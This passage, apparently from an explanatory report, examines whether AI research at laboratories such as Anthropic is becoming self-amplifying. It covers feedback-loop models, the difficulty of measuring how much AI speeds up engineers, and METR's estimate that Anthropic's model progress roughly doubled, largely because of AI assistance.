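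The calibration also predates METR's November report, which estimated that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. Given that report, Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) now thinks each gain on the index adds much more research labour than he had believed, because the extra labour arrived with only about two years' worth of ordinary progress on the index. He is less sure how much extra labour raises total research effort, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit it. He also slightly raised his estimate of how much capability a given research effort produces.

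Davidson points out that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must raise the estimate for at least one link in the loop, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also grew faster. A reader who doubts that AI added much labour therefore has more reason to think that research effort pays off well. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way". The 0.6 is best treated as a rough average for the period up to mid-2026, and the present figure is probably higher.

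The calculation also leaves out the revenue that a better model brings in, which buys chips and data for the next one. Computing power that a laboratory buys this way is part of the loop rather than an outside input. Cunningham and colleagues add such routes to the left-hand side of the condition, so a product of 0.6 would be enough if the routes through revenue contributed more than 0.4. They have little evidence of how large that contribution is. They expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly, and investors still finance most laboratory spending.

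### How much of a gain reaches the successor

A survey of engineers measures how much AI helps them at their desks, but only part of the extra work reaches the next model. Burtsev has a separate term for that part. His model describes a whole research system, including the people and the machines, with three main quantities:

- *Gain* is how much an improvement in AI research capability would raise later research productivity if nothing went to waste.
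- *Operational closure* is the fraction of that gain, from 0 to 1, that survives the development process and reaches the successor.
- *Hardness* is how quickly direct improvement becomes less productive as capability advances.

Burtsev measures capability, x, by what it costs AI to complete a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard. The scale is logarithmic, so halving the cost of every task adds about 0.69 to x. If one ignores delays for the moment, his equation for the speed of improvement is

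speed = r × f(x) × e^Φ(x)

In this equation r is baseline productivity, which depends on staff, money and chips (it is not the elasticity r above). The function f(x) falls as the problems get harder, and e^Φ(x) is the factor by which AI multiplies research productivity. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a small step in x then changes the logarithm of the speed at the rate

closure × gain − hardness

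Improvement speeds up if this is positive. Burtsev expresses the same condition as a ratio, which he calls the recursive reproduction number:

R = (closure × gain) / hardness > 1

The name recalls the reproduction number of an epidemic, the average number of people each infected person infects. Here, R measures whether an improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle.

If algorithmic efficiency is measured on a logarithmic scale and there is no delay, these quantities correspond closely to the elasticities, with hardness matching 1 − d and closure × gain matching r × u × c. Burtsev's R is then the same product that came to about 0.6, although survey answers leave out some of the losses that closure covers.

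Suppose that gain is 2, hardness is 1 and closure is 0.4. An improvement worth 1 per cent could raise research productivity by 2 per cent, but only 0.8 per cent reaches the successor, and the next improvement is 1 per cent harder. R is 0.8, so the effect of the improvement fades. The laboratory then reorganises its review so that experienced researchers look at the most promising results first and engineers test changes in conditions closer to a full-scale training run. If closure rises to 0.6, then 1.2 per cent reaches the successor, while the next improvement is still 1 per cent harder. R is now 1.2, so the loop amplifies itself, although the model is no more intelligent than before.

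Better human review can therefore start the loop. If a laboratory then dropped its reviewers to save time and wasted training runs on faulty changes, closure might fall back to 0.4 and the loop could stop. Burtsev points out that a highly autonomous process can have low closure because its results fail evaluation, cannot run safely or never reach a successor. The method that Anthropic's agents found for weak supervisors partly has this problem, because it did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

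Closure can also fall when agents produce more useful changes than reviewers can integrate. If reviewers can integrate 60 a week and better agents raise submissions from 60 to 110, the laboratory still integrates 60, and the other 50 wait without improving the next model. More capable agents help such a laboratory little until it adds reviewers or finds a faster way to check changes, either of which could help a lot.

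Burtsev's quantities are harder to measure than those of Cunningham and colleagues. He says existing evidence does not separately identify gain, closure or hardness, and he chose the values in his simulations to illustrate different kinds of behaviour. The example shows that review can determine whether the loop amplifies, but not that any laboratory has a closure near 0.4 or 0.6.

### The length of a cycle

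An improvement helps with further research only once a successor that contains it is at work. Burtsev calls this wait the feedback delay, which is the cycle time of the loop. He sets it to six months in his main simulations, as a plausible value.

The delay doesn't affect whether R exceeds 1, but it limits how fast the amplification can be. Suppose a lucky discovery puts a laboratory slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. With R at 1.2, each cycle can make that lead at most 1.2 times as large. The lead therefore grows at a yearly rate of no more than

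ln(R) / delay

For R = 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the limit is 0.182 / 0.5, or about 0.36 a year, so the lead takes at least 1.9 years to double. With a three-month cycle, the minimum falls to 0.95 years. Both minimums equal 3.8 cycles. These doubling times apply only to the lead, and the model's total capability may grow much faster or slower.

A laboratory gets close to this limit only if it does a lot of research within each cycle. The next table gives solutions of Burtsev's equation for R = 1.2 and a hardness of 1. A research pace of 1 means x rises by one unit a year, which cuts the cost of the fixed tasks by 63 per cent.

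| Research pace | Doubling time, six-month cycle | Doubling time, three-month cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 2 | 3.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 10 | 2.3 years | 1.3 years |
| No limit | 1.9 years | 0.95 years |

At a pace of 1, doubling the amount of research shortens the doubling time more than halving the cycle does. At a pace of 10, even unlimited research would save the six-month laboratory less than half a year, while shortening the cycle to three months would save a full year. As agents run experiments faster, further speedups therefore have less and less effect on the amplification rate if the laboratory still trains and tests a successor only twice a year.

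Human review also adds to the delay, but only slightly unless it takes months. Adding two weeks to a 26-week cycle raises the minimum doubling time from 1.9 years to about 2. If those two weeks of review raise closure from 0.4 to 0.6, the loop becomes self-amplifying, though each cycle is slightly slower. Careful review can therefore make self-improvement work better while still serving as a safeguard.

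### Fast progress and slow amplification

A laboratory can improve its models very quickly while R stays at 0.8. Suppose it raises enough money for ten times the chips and several times the staff. Baseline productivity jumps, and new models score much higher. But the laboratory also exhausts the easier ideas faster, and the ratio of feedback to hardness stays the same. Once the spending levels off, progress slows.

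AI may still contribute a great deal in such a laboratory. With R at 0.8, each improvement leads to another 0.8 of an improvement in the next cycle, then 0.64, then 0.51. Including the original improvement, the series adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.8), or five times the original. A permanent boost from outside would therefore eventually raise capability five times as much as it would without feedback. An observer could easily mistake this for a self-sustaining process, because AI is responsible for most of the gain.

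Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company will meet when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, based on METR's report, that Anthropic appears to have crossed it already. Crossing it would not show that AI assistance has become self-amplifying, because the threshold concerns only speed and its cause, and a laboratory with R at 0.8 could cross it.

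In her post, Cotra also extrapolates to superintelligence within a year, but she calls this naive and makes it conditional on the acceleration compounding. Without further outside inputs, the acceleration can compound only if R exceeds 1. The doubled pace makes that more plausible, but the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues shows that one would need to know much more than the pace to tell whether R exceeds 1.

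The opposite case is a laboratory with R at 1.02. It is over the threshold, but with a six-month cycle its lead takes at least 17 years to double, and much longer at an ordinary research pace. After five years, or ten cycles, an early lead of 1 would grow to at most about 1.22. In a second laboratory with R at 0.98, the same lead would shrink to roughly 0.82. No existing benchmark could reliably distinguish these two laboratories, because new chips, new staff and luck also affect results.

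Amplification that nobody can notice arguably doesn't deserve the name. Gain, closure and hardness would all change many times over 17 years, so an initial R of 1.02 would do little to predict the outcome. Crossing 1 is therefore a poor warning sign on its own. How far R is above 1, how fast it is rising and how long a cycle takes are much more informative. R could also fall again as research gets harder, so even strong amplification may be temporary.

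If outside inputs were frozen, a slowly amplifying laboratory with R at 1.02 would continue to speed up very gradually, while a merely fast one with R at 0.8 would slow down. Laboratories are unlikely to run that experiment, so Burtsev recommends estimating gain and hardness over successive development cycles. The useful evidence would be that each addition to research capability contributes more to the next one than the previous addition did. Steep benchmark gains are weaker evidence because they can have many other causes.

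### Laboratories that cross the threshold together

Laboratories read one another's papers, use the same software, hire one another's staff and sometimes have access to the same models. An improvement in one can therefore raise research productivity in another, and the second laboratory may then produce something useful to the first. This effect is missing from the discussion so far, which treated each laboratory as working alone.

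Two laboratories can together amplify improvements that would fade if either worked alone. Suppose each has an R of 0.7, and an improvement in either one also produces 0.4 of an improvement in the other. If laboratory A makes an advance worth 1, then after one cycle A has 0.7 and B has 0.4, a total of 1.1. In the next cycle, A gets 0.49 from its own work and 0.16 from B, while B gets 0.28 from its own work and 0.28 from A, a total of 1.21. The total grows by 10 per cent per cycle.

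Burtsev treats the general case with a table of numbers, or matrix. The entries on the diagonal are the laboratories' own reproduction numbers, and the others give the transfers between them, adjusted for how hard further progress is for the receiving laboratory. The network amplifies when the spectral radius of the matrix exceeds 1. This is the factor by which repeated cycles eventually multiply an improvement across the whole network. For two laboratories with the same internal figure, it is

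internal R + √(transfer from A to B × transfer from B to A)

In the example, this gives 0.7 + √(0.4 × 0.4) = 1.1. If B learned a lot from A but A learned nothing from B, the square root would be zero and the network would stay at 0.7. Copying can help a rival catch up, but it cannot make the pair self-amplifying unless each learns from the other.

Burtsev compares three networks in simulations. In the first, closed laboratories share little, and the leader's own R is exactly 1. In the second, an open group shares a lot, although every member's R is below 1 and research effort is 20 per cent below the reference level. In the third, competing national blocs put in 20 per cent more effort but take longer to absorb each other's advances. He records when the first member of each network reaches two levels of capability, which he labels artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence.

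The competing blocs reach the lower level first, after 9 years, because they put in more effort. The open group follows after 9.8 years and the closed laboratories after 10.4. The open group then reaches the higher level first because its stronger sharing gets it there in another 2.8 years, compared with 4.4 for the blocs and 6.1 for the closed laboratories. Burtsev chose both the levels and the parameters for illustration, so the years are not forecasts.

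Laboratories probably gain less from each other's work than a count of shared papers and software would suggest. A laboratory gains little from a method it would have found itself a month later, and a technique that suits one company's code may not work in another's. But a single model that many laboratories use for research could spread an improvement to all of them at once.

Anthropic evidently thinks transfers are worth preventing. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish also said that publication might give others a roadmap for going faster, and he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In Burtsev's terms, secrecy keeps the transfers between laboratories small. It also leaves outsiders without the data they would need to estimate how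 close the laboratories are to the threshold, individually or together.

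## Measuring how much AI speeds up engineers

Uplift is how much more a person or team achieves with AI than they would have achieved without it. Nobody can observe what they would have achieved without it, because an engineer who used AI last month did not also work that month without AI. When Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the loop is, they had to rely on engineers' own reports of how much Claude helps them.

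To measure the speedup, researchers need to estimate how much engineers would have done without AI. They can use output from earlier years, but the company and its projects have changed since then. They can ask engineers to guess, or forbid AI on randomly chosen tasks, which works only if engineers agree to go without it. They can also count finished products, but much useful work never becomes a product.

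### One engineer, three kinds of uplift

People use "uplift" for a person's speed on a task, for the value of everything that person produces, and for the pace of a whole project. An example adapted from a note by METR (2026) shows how much these can differ. An engineer works eight hours a day, writing documents and pull requests (sets of code changes that colleagues review before merging). A document takes one hour. A pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The value of the day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, so neither is worth much without the other. The engineer maximizes this value by spending four hours on each, with or without AI.

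The engineer therefore writes four documents a day either way, but AI raises the number of pull requests from 0.8 to 4. The pace of the project also depends on computing power for experiments. METR researcher Kwa (2026) uses a rough formula from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which pace is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The last row of the table applies this formula to a project where everyone gains as much from AI as this engineer does and computing power stays the same.

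| Quantity | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on a pull request | 5 hours / 1 hour | 5 |
| Value of the engineer's total output | √(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8) | 2.2 |
| Pace of the project | 2.24^0.55 | 1.6 |

Measuring uplift by time gives two more answers. The engineer could do a day's work from before AI in 4.8 hours with AI, an uplift of 1.7. The work they now do in a day with AI would take 24 hours without it, an uplift of 3. METR shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the uplift in value lies between these two figures. The main assumption is that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. An engineer who asks how long today's work would have taken without AI therefore overestimates the uplift in value, because without AI they would have chosen different work.

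### Work that people do because it is cheap

The gap is widest for tasks that people take on only because AI has made them quick, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". METR's (2026) report on a survey of technical workers gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI made no difference to the rest of the week, the same work would have taken 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 weeks without AI. The academic can honestly report a speed-up of 3.9, although colleagues see only a normal week's research and a small website.

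Building the website can still be sensible. Suppose it takes four hours with AI and would take 120 by hand. The academic never built one before but does now, so it is presumably worth at least four hours of other work but less than 120. A measure based on time saved values it at the full 120.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show in *Formal Uplift* that this kind of overstatement has no upper limit. One of them began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. He had built almost none before, which they take as evidence that the apps were worth little compared with the effort they used to take.

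Extra work that engineers take on only because AI makes it easy inflates measures of speed. It also inflates estimates of the value of their output if those estimates are based on hours saved or code written, because a line of code in an unnecessary dashboard counts as much as one that repairs a training run. For example, Anthropic says that in April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes may well be valuable, but Anthropic lists them among work that would not otherwise have happened, presumably because nobody had thought them worth four years of an engineer's time.

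### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's best-known figure is that its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021 to 2025 in another, but output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the merged code.

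Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Anthropic still considers the figure a sign of real acceleration, since the company does not reward staff for writing more lines.

Kwa tries to estimate how large the true gain could be. In his simplest model, which has the same form as the example above, he assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helps only with coding, and that the value of their work is the square root of the product of code output and everything else. Eight times as much code then makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. More generally, if coding took a share β of researchers' time before AI and code output has risen by a factor of M, the uplift is M^β.

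Using the square root assumes a particular elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. At zero, code can't replace other work at all, so extra code alone is useless. Kwa recalculates the uplift for other values, keeping the eightfold output fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift in value |
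|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time away from coding, so they could produce eight times as much code only if AI had made each hour of coding enormously more productive. When code is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects almost cancel when code output has risen by a factor of about e², or 7.4, which happens to be close to 8.

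The estimate is far more sensitive to the share of researchers' time that coding used to take. Kwa sets this share at half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and says he is quite unsure of it. If the share was a third, the same formula gives an uplift of 2, and if it was a quarter, the uplift is 1.7.

A line of code may also be worth less than it used to be. If AI speeds up routine code much more than high-stakes code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Taking a middle value of 1.83 brings the estimate down to about 2. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the recent increase, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the baseline.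 Output then rose to 5.8 times the baseline and later to 8 times.

That is a reasonable answer about wordiness, but it does not address code that is barely worth having. As code takes less effort to produce, more trivial projects become worth doing. Kwa has seen this at METR, where people have AI build things like a diagram of every dependency between the tasks in a project. His colleague Nate Rush thinks the true increase in useful code could be closer to 2.5-fold, which would mean an uplift of about 1.6 in the simplest model. Rush also objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from one metric.

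Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. The true figure could be higher, since AI presumably helps with more than code. If it made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, the simplest estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

None of these figures measures the pace of Anthropic's research. By Greenblatt's formula, if every researcher became 2.83 times as productive, research would move 1.77 times as fast. This fits the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic said AI had come "well short" of doubling the overall pace of its progress. By the same formula, researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace without more computing power.

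### What engineers report

Cunningham and colleagues used a fourfold uplift, which was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams. Respondents compared their output with Mythos Preview to what they would have produced without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. That restriction should exclude most of the extra work people do only because AI makes it easy. But METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys instead think about the tasks they do now and how long those would have taken by hand.

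Anthropic expects the true uplift in March to have been somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. Greenblatt's formula also suggests a lower figure. A fourfold uplift in value across all of Anthropic's research staff would have made progress 2.1 times as fast, but a month later Anthropic put the effect well short of a doubling. The formula is rough, but the poll probably measured something narrower than value, or respondents overestimated their uplift.

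Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes that a third party run such surveys. It says the most interesting views would be those of employees who know exactly which kind of uplift the question is about.

METR tried to separate speed from value in its own survey, which 349 technical workers answered between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported a threefold speed-up. METR also asked about value in three ways, including how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and how many copies of the respondent without AI the team would have to hire. The median increases in value were between 1.4x and 2x.

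Even these estimates may be too high. Seven people gave answers of at least 10 to two or more of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff reported less uplift than any other group, possibly because they knew how badly people had judged it before. The sample also isn't representative, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part.

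METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey of staff who used Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited the survey when it argued that this model and less capable ones posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. In its review, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own evaluations.

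The March poll was large, but a large sample cannot correct an error that most respondents make. The same applies to the self-reports of roughly 12x in METR's November report on Anthropic.

### Trials with and without AI

The best evidence that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up comes from a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects for $150 an hour. They described each task in advance, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. Because the assignment was random, the tasks done without AI show about how long the AI-assisted tasks would have taken without it.

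The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). They believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, so they overestimated its effect by roughly 40 percentage points. In METR's later survey, the median respondent recalled an uplift in value of 1.3 for March 2025, when the trial was under way. The survey respondents were different people doing different work, but the trial is a good reason to distrust such recollections.

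The slowdown in the first trial is weak evidence about today's tools. METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the original developers took 18 per cent less time (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new ones took 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero effect, and METR thinks both results probably understate the benefit.

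By then many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 20 hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to two hours each. Using AI would reduce the total from 200 hours to 128, a saving of 36 per cent. If the developer submits to a trial only the six tasks that AI doesn't help with, the trial will show no saving.

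METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to give up AI. Some developers didn't finish some of the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken.

These problems will get worse as AI improves, because developers will give up more by working without it. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay. It could also assign each developer to do all their work either with AI or without it, which would make it harder to hold back particular tasks but would deter more people from joining. Giving developers fixed tasks would prevent them from holding any back, but the trial would then measure only speed and miss whatever people gain by changing what they work on.

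### From code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured AI's effect on later stages of software development. It studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers one year earlier. Using the earlier year avoids comparing adopters with people whose AI use went undetected. The table shows the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a packaged version for users.

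| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated |

The main result is that AI raised commits by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. The 180 per cent is roughly the sum of the effects of all three kinds of tool, whereas the 30 per cent leaves out agents working alone, which cannot release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140 per cent, still far more than the rise in releases.

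The figures for lines of code are the most useful for interpreting Anthropic's claim of an eightfold increase. Developers who worked alongside agents changed 8.4 times as many lines as before, but made only about twice as many commits and a fifth more releases.

Anthropic's engineers may well gain more or less than this. They aim to build better models, and a count of public releases measures that poorly. The averages also weight every developer equally, and the least active quarter gained much more from agents working alongside them (217 per cent more commits) than the most active quarter (62 per cent). Engineers at an AI laboratory are probably more like the most active quarter. Developers also tend to adopt new tools when they are about to be busy, although the matching should remove much of this bias. As a check, the study looked at Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found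 a lasting increase in commits of only about 23 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work that remains at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the effort put into the next. Such a low figure is hard to reconcile with Kwa's model. Even at 0.3, Anthropic's staff would need to code more than 100 times as fast per hour and spend under 4 per cent of their time coding, which Kwa considers implausible.

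The two elasticities measure different things, so they do not directly contradict each other. But Kwa's model assumes that people write more code only when nothing else they could do is worth more. If laboratories have bottlenecks like those on GitHub, a simpler explanation for much of the eightfold increase is that people are writing code of little value.

Even the number of releases may overstate the benefit to users. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four software marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. In Eastwood's MIT Sloan School of Management article *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer advises companies to move people and resources to the late stages, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. Anthropic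 has run into the same difficulty, with human review becoming a bottleneck as Claude produced more code. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law.

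## Measuring whether AI progress itself is speeding up

Engineers who work several times as fast don't necessarily bring the next model any closer, because their extra code may wait for review or a training run. A more direct test is whether successive models gain more points a year on a capability index than they used to. If they do, progress has sped up, but the index can't show whether AI caused it, since more chips, more staff or a lucky discovery could produce the same result.

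METR tried to answer both questions at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI. The size of the speedup is very uncertain, and outsiders can check little of the evidence that AI caused it.

### Comparing two slopes

Researchers can measure a change of pace by plotting each model's index score against its date, then fitting one straight line to the models before a chosen break date and another to the models after it. Each line's slope is the rate of progress in points per year, and the acceleration is the later slope divided by the earlier one. If scores rose by 10 points a year before the break and 19 a year after it, the acceleration is 1.9.

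On the scale Cunningham and colleagues use, a straight line represents exponential growth, and a steeper line means the growth rate has risen.

A single unusually good model can make progress look faster than it is. Suppose scores had been rising by 10 points a year, then jumped by 9 points and went on rising at the old pace. After a year they would be 19 points higher, the same gain as if the pace had risen to 19 points a year. Halfway through that year, the gain would be 14 points after a jump and 9.5 at the faster pace. By the end of the second year, it would be 29 points after a jump and 38 at the faster pace. Telling the two cases apart therefore requires several models from after the change, and the most recent ones matter most.

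### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

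Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's summary of the data it saw, which included benchmark scores for internal models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, training compute, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to provide information. METR did not try the unreleased models itself. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR never asked to try them and worked from records and interviews instead.

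The newer, unreleased models made a lasting change in pace look more likely than a one-time jump. thezvi concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The Indian Express lists three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs finished between July and October. METR dated such models from the day most Anthropic employees could use them, which puts them on the same timeline as public releases.

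The table compares the main estimates. Each is a multiple of the earlier pace, which METR measured from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
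| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The main analysis uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier pace, making nearly two years of ordinary progress in one. The Haiku system card gives a lower figure. METR's explanation, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The overall judgement also draws on non-public evidence, and METR's team was not unanimous about it.

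### How firm the 1.9 is

The 95 per cent interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing an assumption about how difficulty varies among the tasks in a benchmark, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

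This assumption matters because the index estimates ability from percentage scores. Suppose a model solves 40 per cent of the tasks in a benchmark and its successor solves 80 per cent. A small gain in ability explains the difference if the tasks are all about equally hard, but if their difficulty varies widely, the successor must be much more capable, because it solves tasks far beyond its predecessor's ability. Newer models also tend to get most of their scores from newer benchmarks, so changing the assumption can make recent gains look larger or smaller relative to earlier ones.

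A speedup factor of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic gained about five extra weeks of progress in a year, which would be hard to notice, while a factor of 2.9 would mean it gained almost two extra years. All of METR's variants give a figure above 1, so the evidence for some speedup is stronger than the evidence for a doubling.

The October 2025 break date is another weak point. If analysts pick a date after looking at the scores, they are likely to pick the place where the bend looks sharpest, which tends to exaggerate the change. The earlier period could also be a poor baseline. Infobae reports METR's own warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was 25 per cent higher than the measured baseline, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.5.

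METR offers two explanations for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case part of the later gain is only catching up and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its models are the better guide to real progress and 1.9 is more accurate. The scores alone don't favour either explanation.

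Benchmarks also contain only tasks that someone has specified clearly and that a program or language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, NewsBreak, 2026) reports METR's caution that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Lee raised the same doubt about METR's time horizons well before METR's assessment, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Lee also thought the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact, since METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

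The November assessment partly addresses Lee's point about noise, because a few hard tasks affect an index of many benchmarks less than a single test suite, and METR could add several later models. It doesn't address the doubt about messy work. A self-improvement loop may not need messy work to speed up, because laboratories have plenty of clearly specified problems whose solutions go into the next model. But Anthropic's results for weak supervisors did not transfer cleanly to large models, and an index doesn't measure that kind of loss.

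More testing of the same kind may not help much. After its earlier assessment, METR assessed public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Whether AI is the cause

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration. If Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would contribute 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and everything else 0.18. Without AI assistance, the pace would still be about 1.2 times the old one.

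The argument behind the estimate has roughly this form:

1. Anthropic's models have improved faster since October 2025 than they did before.
2. Faster growth in training compute did not cause this.
3. Hiring, better data and other causes unrelated to AI assistance explain only a minority of the present acceleration.
4. AI helps Anthropic's researchers enough to explain the rest.
5. AI therefore accounts for most of the present acceleration.

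METR is most confident in ruling out training compute as the cause of the steeper slope. Anthropic has kept buying chips, but the earlier trend already included steady growth in computing power, so continuing that growth would only have kept the slope the same. Training compute would have had to grow faster than before to steepen it, and METR had the figures to check whether it did.

Computing power for experiments and the number of researchers are separate inputs. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speedup, and that the company's staff did not agree on how much of it came from AI.

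Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, provides a way to judge how far hiring could go. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If training compute grows at its usual rate, any acceleration has to come entirely from faster algorithmic progress. She estimates that algorithmic progress has to go about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast. That range follows if better algorithms supplied between half and two thirds of the earlier progress.

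Cotra's formula for the pace of algorithmic progress is much like Greenblatt's, but it gives labour and experiment compute equal weight. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by a factor equal to the square of the desired speedup. The next table applies her steps to the range of METR's estimates.

| Overall pace | Pace of algorithmic progress | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
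| 1.1 times | 1.15 to 1.2 times | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 2.9 times | 3.9 to 4.8 times | 15 to 23 times |

The last column shows the labour needed beyond what the company's usual hiring would have supplied. A fast-growing company might find 1.4 times as many researchers, perhaps 3 times as many. It could hardly find 6 to 9 times as many in a year, and Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring would have doubled the pace, because people in large teams get in each other's way. AI is therefore by far the most plausible source of the extra labour if the pace did double, though hiring alone could explain a rise of only a tenth. Attributing the speed-up to AI thus depends on the size of the slope change, which is uncertain.

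Evidence from Anthropic's staff suggests that AI could supply a lot of labour. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. In informal emoji polls on Slack, employees reported on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express notes that this is double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

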